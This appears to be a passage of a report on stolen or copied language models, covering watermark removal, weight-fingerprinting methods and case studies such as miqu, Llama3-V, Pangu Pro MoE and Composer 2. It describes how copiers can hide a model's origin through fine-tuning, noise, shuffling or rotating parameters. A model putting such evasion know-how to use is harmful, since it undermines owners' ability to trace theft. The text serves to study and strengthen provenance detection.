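The argument holds only for the fairly narrow group of thieves who want a model for the same task as the owner's, already have most of the right kind of labelled data, and can train the model cheaply. A company with 80% of CIFAR-10 meets these conditions, as does one that wants a small language model it could train for a few thousand dollars. An owner has little reason to worry about an experiment that shows only that such a thief can erase a watermark.

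A test of a classifier's watermark better represents a thief with a real motive if it gives the thief 10% to 30% of the owner's labelled data and as many unlabelled pictures as the thief can download. With 20% of CIFAR-100, the thief in Chen and colleagues' experiments removed the watermark and still had a model about 12 to 14 points more accurate than one trained honestly.

For a large language model, assuming that a thief has limited text is unrealistic, because public text is free and removing a watermark takes very little of it. Pretraining costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or far more, so owners should expect the typical thief to have unlimited ordinary text and a small computing budget.

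## Disputes over copied models in practice

Public disputes over copied language models look quite different from the removal experiments. In the four below, only one owner mentioned a planted watermark, and there is no sign that any copier fine-tuned a model to remove one.

| Dispute | What the copier had | Known changes | What pointed to the source | Planned watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miqu, January 2024 | A leaked parameter file | None known | Prompt format, then the owner's statement | Yes, role unknown |
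| Llama3-V, June 2024 | Public parameters and code | New variable names, probably added noise | Matching files and a shared secret ability | None mentioned |
| Pangu Pro MoE, July 2025 (denied) | Public parameters, if the claim is true | Alleged enlargement and long further training | Parameter statistics | None mentioned |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | Authorised access to an open-weight model | Heavy further training | A model name in network traffic | None mentioned |

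### A leaked model with a watermark

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. It came close to GPT-4 on one test and used the same prompt format as the models of Mistral, a French AI company. Some people guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantised". (Quantising a model means storing its parameters with fewer digits so it can run on cheaper computers.) Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had "leaked a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

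Mensch didn't say what kind of watermark it was or whether Mistral had used it. If each customer's copy had its own mark, Mistral could have identified the source of the leak from the uploaded file, and Mensch did know that the source was a customer's employee. But only a few customers had the model, so Mistral could also have asked them. It could recognise the model without a watermark by comparing the upload with its own file.

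A planted watermark would help more in a dispute over closely related models. Mistral had trained this model from Llama 2, so its parameters probably resemble those of many other Llama 2 derivatives. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares a model's parameters with those of known base models and reports a tie when two closely related bases fit almost equally well. A watermark carried by only one of the related models could break the tie.

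Mensch also commented on the upload, suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution". In the discussion thread, *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether quantising had bypassed the watermark, and another answered that Mistral had distributed the model in that form. Users had also converted the file back to 16-bit numbers, and one pointed out that anyone could now train it further. Such training might have erased the watermark by accident, but outsiders can't check without Mistral's key.

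### An ability nobody had announced

MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 is an open-weight model that answers questions about pictures, developed by the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. In 2024 a project called Llama3-V published a very similar model as its own work. A Hugging Face user, pzc163, accused the project of theft on MiniCPM's page there, pointing out that the two models had the same structure and that their code differed mainly in formatting and variable names. The models also shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), which included special tokens that MiniCPM's developers had newly defined. Llama3-V's author said the tokenizer came from an older MiniCPM model, but that model's tokenizer file was different.

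Shared code doesn't prove that the parameters are the same, so MiniCPM's developers checked the parameters separately and posted the results in the same discussion. Llama3-V's parameter file ran correctly in their own code after they changed the parameter names. They also tested an ability they had never announced, reading characters written on bamboo strips in China more than 2,000 years ago. They had trained MiniCPM to do this using scans that they had labelled themselves and not yet published. On 1,000 images of these characters, Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same reading 87% of the time. For the other pairs of models they compared, the agreement was zero.

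The mistakes are even stronger evidence. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, with 182 images in both groups. Both models were therefore right on

1,000 − 236 − 194 + 182 = 752 images

The two models agreed on about 870 images, so they must have given the same wrong reading on roughly 118. Two honest teams with good data might train models that share correct readings and perhaps a few confusions between similar characters, but their models would be very unlikely to share 118 errors.

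The bamboo characters worked like an unplanned trigger set. No sealed commitment proved the set's date, so outsiders had to take the developers' word that the scans had never been public. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) repeats ModelBest's account that the team had spent months scanning and labelling the characters. The dispute didn't depend on the developers' word, because two of Llama3-V's authors apologised on 3 June, as Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'* (2024) reported.

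The copiers seem to have done little to disguise the model. When MiniCPM's developers added random noise to their own model's parameters, the noisy model scored almost exactly like Llama3-V. Noise hides a copy poorly. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) added noise to the word entries of two language models. When the noise was as large as the entries themselves, the models did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, but a comparison with the originals still gave over 99% of the highest possible score.

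Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures might have hidden the bamboo ability better, since such training doesn't maintain it. The copiers presumably didn't know about the ability, so they couldn't have targeted it.

### A statistical match and a denial

On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its language model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B. The accusation, made in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), rests on the natural statistics of the parameters, not on a planted mark. Each of a language model's many layers contains four tables of numbers, called Q, K, V and O, that control which earlier words the model attends to. Yoon and colleagues measured the spread of the numbers in each table and, for each type of table, plotted the values as a curve across the layers. They then calculated how closely the curves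 of two models correlate.

For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7, but pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. The curves also matched for several models whose makers openly say they started from another model, including one that Alibaba had enlarged in the way HonestAGI suspected Pangu had been.

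Huawei's research lab denied the claim the next day, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The group's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

Huawei's code also contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. The notice shows that Huawei reused code, which it didn't dispute. The lab said it had properly licensed and marked all open-source components, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. A former employee also claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to a news summary in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). If confirmed, this claim would be more direct evidence about the parameters.

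It seems that a neutral party could have rerun the numbers, contrary to what Bin Adil and Aamir write, because the calculation needs only the two parameter files, and Huawei and Alibaba had published both. It is harder to establish how high two independently trained models can score. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested the same measure in *Who Built This Model?* and found that it was poor at distinguishing independently trained models from models of the same series, even with a cut-off of 0.92. They rescaled the scores, so their 0.92 may not correspond exactly to HonestAGI's 0.927. The measure did far better on the benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used, where it caught 99.2% of related pairs at a false alarm rate of 1%.

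Even a 1% rate matters when the accuser compares many models. HonestAGI compared Pangu with eleven others. If an innocent model had a 1% chance of matching each of them, independently, the chance of at least one match would be

1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 10%

So the correlation is good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle the matter.

Yoon and colleagues also argue that the pattern is robust because it survived Huawei's training, which they put at 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. This argument is circular, because the pattern survived that training only if Pangu came from Qwen. If it did, the natural pattern withstood training on about 300,000 times as many tokens as the 41 million that left a distilled watermark hard to detect in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments.

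### A trace that training has no reason to remove

Zhang and Goldstein offer a stronger test, which also explains why a natural trace could last that long. A language model stores every token as a list of numbers. Anyone can rotate the space these lists lie in and adjust the remaining parameters to match, and the model will give exactly the same answers. Because the loss doesn't depend on the rotation, the gradient doesn't push in that direction, and training leaves the orientation roughly where the random starting parameters put it, which is the kind of stability a watermark designer wants. The argument is approximate for Adam and similar training methods, but it held up well in the experiments.

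To compare two models, Zhang and Goldstein compute the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. For unrelated models it looks random. For a copy it comes close to no rotation at all, or to a simple reordering if someone has shuffled the numbers. They score the closeness as c, which can be at most n, the length of each list, and estimate the probability of such a match between unrelated models as

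p ≈ n! · e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! accounts for the test picking the best of all possible reorderings. In one experiment, all the token lists of Qwen2.5-0.5B were discarded, and the model was trained on 12 billion tokens with a different tokenizer. With n = 896, c reached 325.9, which makes p about 10^−20,800. But after the first 1.6 billion tokens, the test had found nothing significant because the new lists were still mostly untrained.

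The researchers compared 25 models, including Pangu Pro MoE, which they list as a model of unclear origin without accusing anyone. A determined copier who applied a full rotation would also hide the match in the token lists, and the owner would then have to examine the other layers.

### A model name in the traffic

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched its model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer found Kimi's name within hours by routing the tool's network traffic through their own server. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership, so this was undisclosed reuse rather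 than theft.

The Cursor case is relevant here because Cursor changed the model so much. Only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to a Cursor executive in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The rest went into Cursor's own training, far more than any removal experiment has used, and a watermark in Kimi's text would probably not have survived it. Moonshot needed no watermark because Cursor had left the Kimi name in place, a mistake that a thief could easily avoid.

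### When there is no file to compare

A company that accuses a rival of extraction is in a weaker position. The rival's model has different parameters, so neither HonestAGI's measure nor the rotation test can detect the copying. Bin Adil and Aamir say the same of every method that compares parameters. Similar answers are also weak evidence. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical replies to many open-ended prompts. The owner's best evidence is often its own record of who sent which queries, which outsiders can't verify. Watermarks that pass to the copy through the original model's answers could provide independent evidence.

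### Why careful copiers are missing

A thief who removes every trace of a model's origin doesn't end up in a public dispute, so the known cases over-represent careless copiers. Invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 20 of 100 copiers are careless and that half of these get caught, while 80 are careful and only 2% of them do:

share of careless copiers among known cases = (20 · 0.5) / (20 · 0.5 + 80 · 0.02) ≈ 86%

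In this example, careless copiers are a fifth of all copiers but six sevenths of those the public hears about. The probability that the next five public cases all involve careless copiers is (6/7)⁵, or about 46%. A run of such cases is therefore weak evidence that careful removal is rare.

The sample has other gaps. In three of the four disputes, the copy or alleged copy was a file that anyone could download, so outsiders could inspect it. They have much less to examine when a company quietly runs a stolen model behind its own service. The sample may also be missing cases in which a watermark worked, since an owner who identifies a thief with a secret mark may prefer to settle privately rather than reveal the mark.

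Chance also determines which files anyone examines. Bin Adil and Aamir report that Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million model repositories and that over 60% of its models don't name the model they came from. They say investigations happen when someone with the right skills has free time. They mention Reflection-70B, which its makers advertised as a breakthrough in September 2024. Volunteers then compared its parameters with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up.

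Routine scanning would reduce this part of the problem. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model and takes about two minutes. In their test, it identified the correct parent of all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. But a tool with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3% could also get through 107 comparisons without one, and at that rate, scanning 2.9 million repositories could produce some 80,000 false matches. The tool would also miss many careful copiers, because shuffling or rotating a model's parameters defeats three of the tool's four kinds of evidence.
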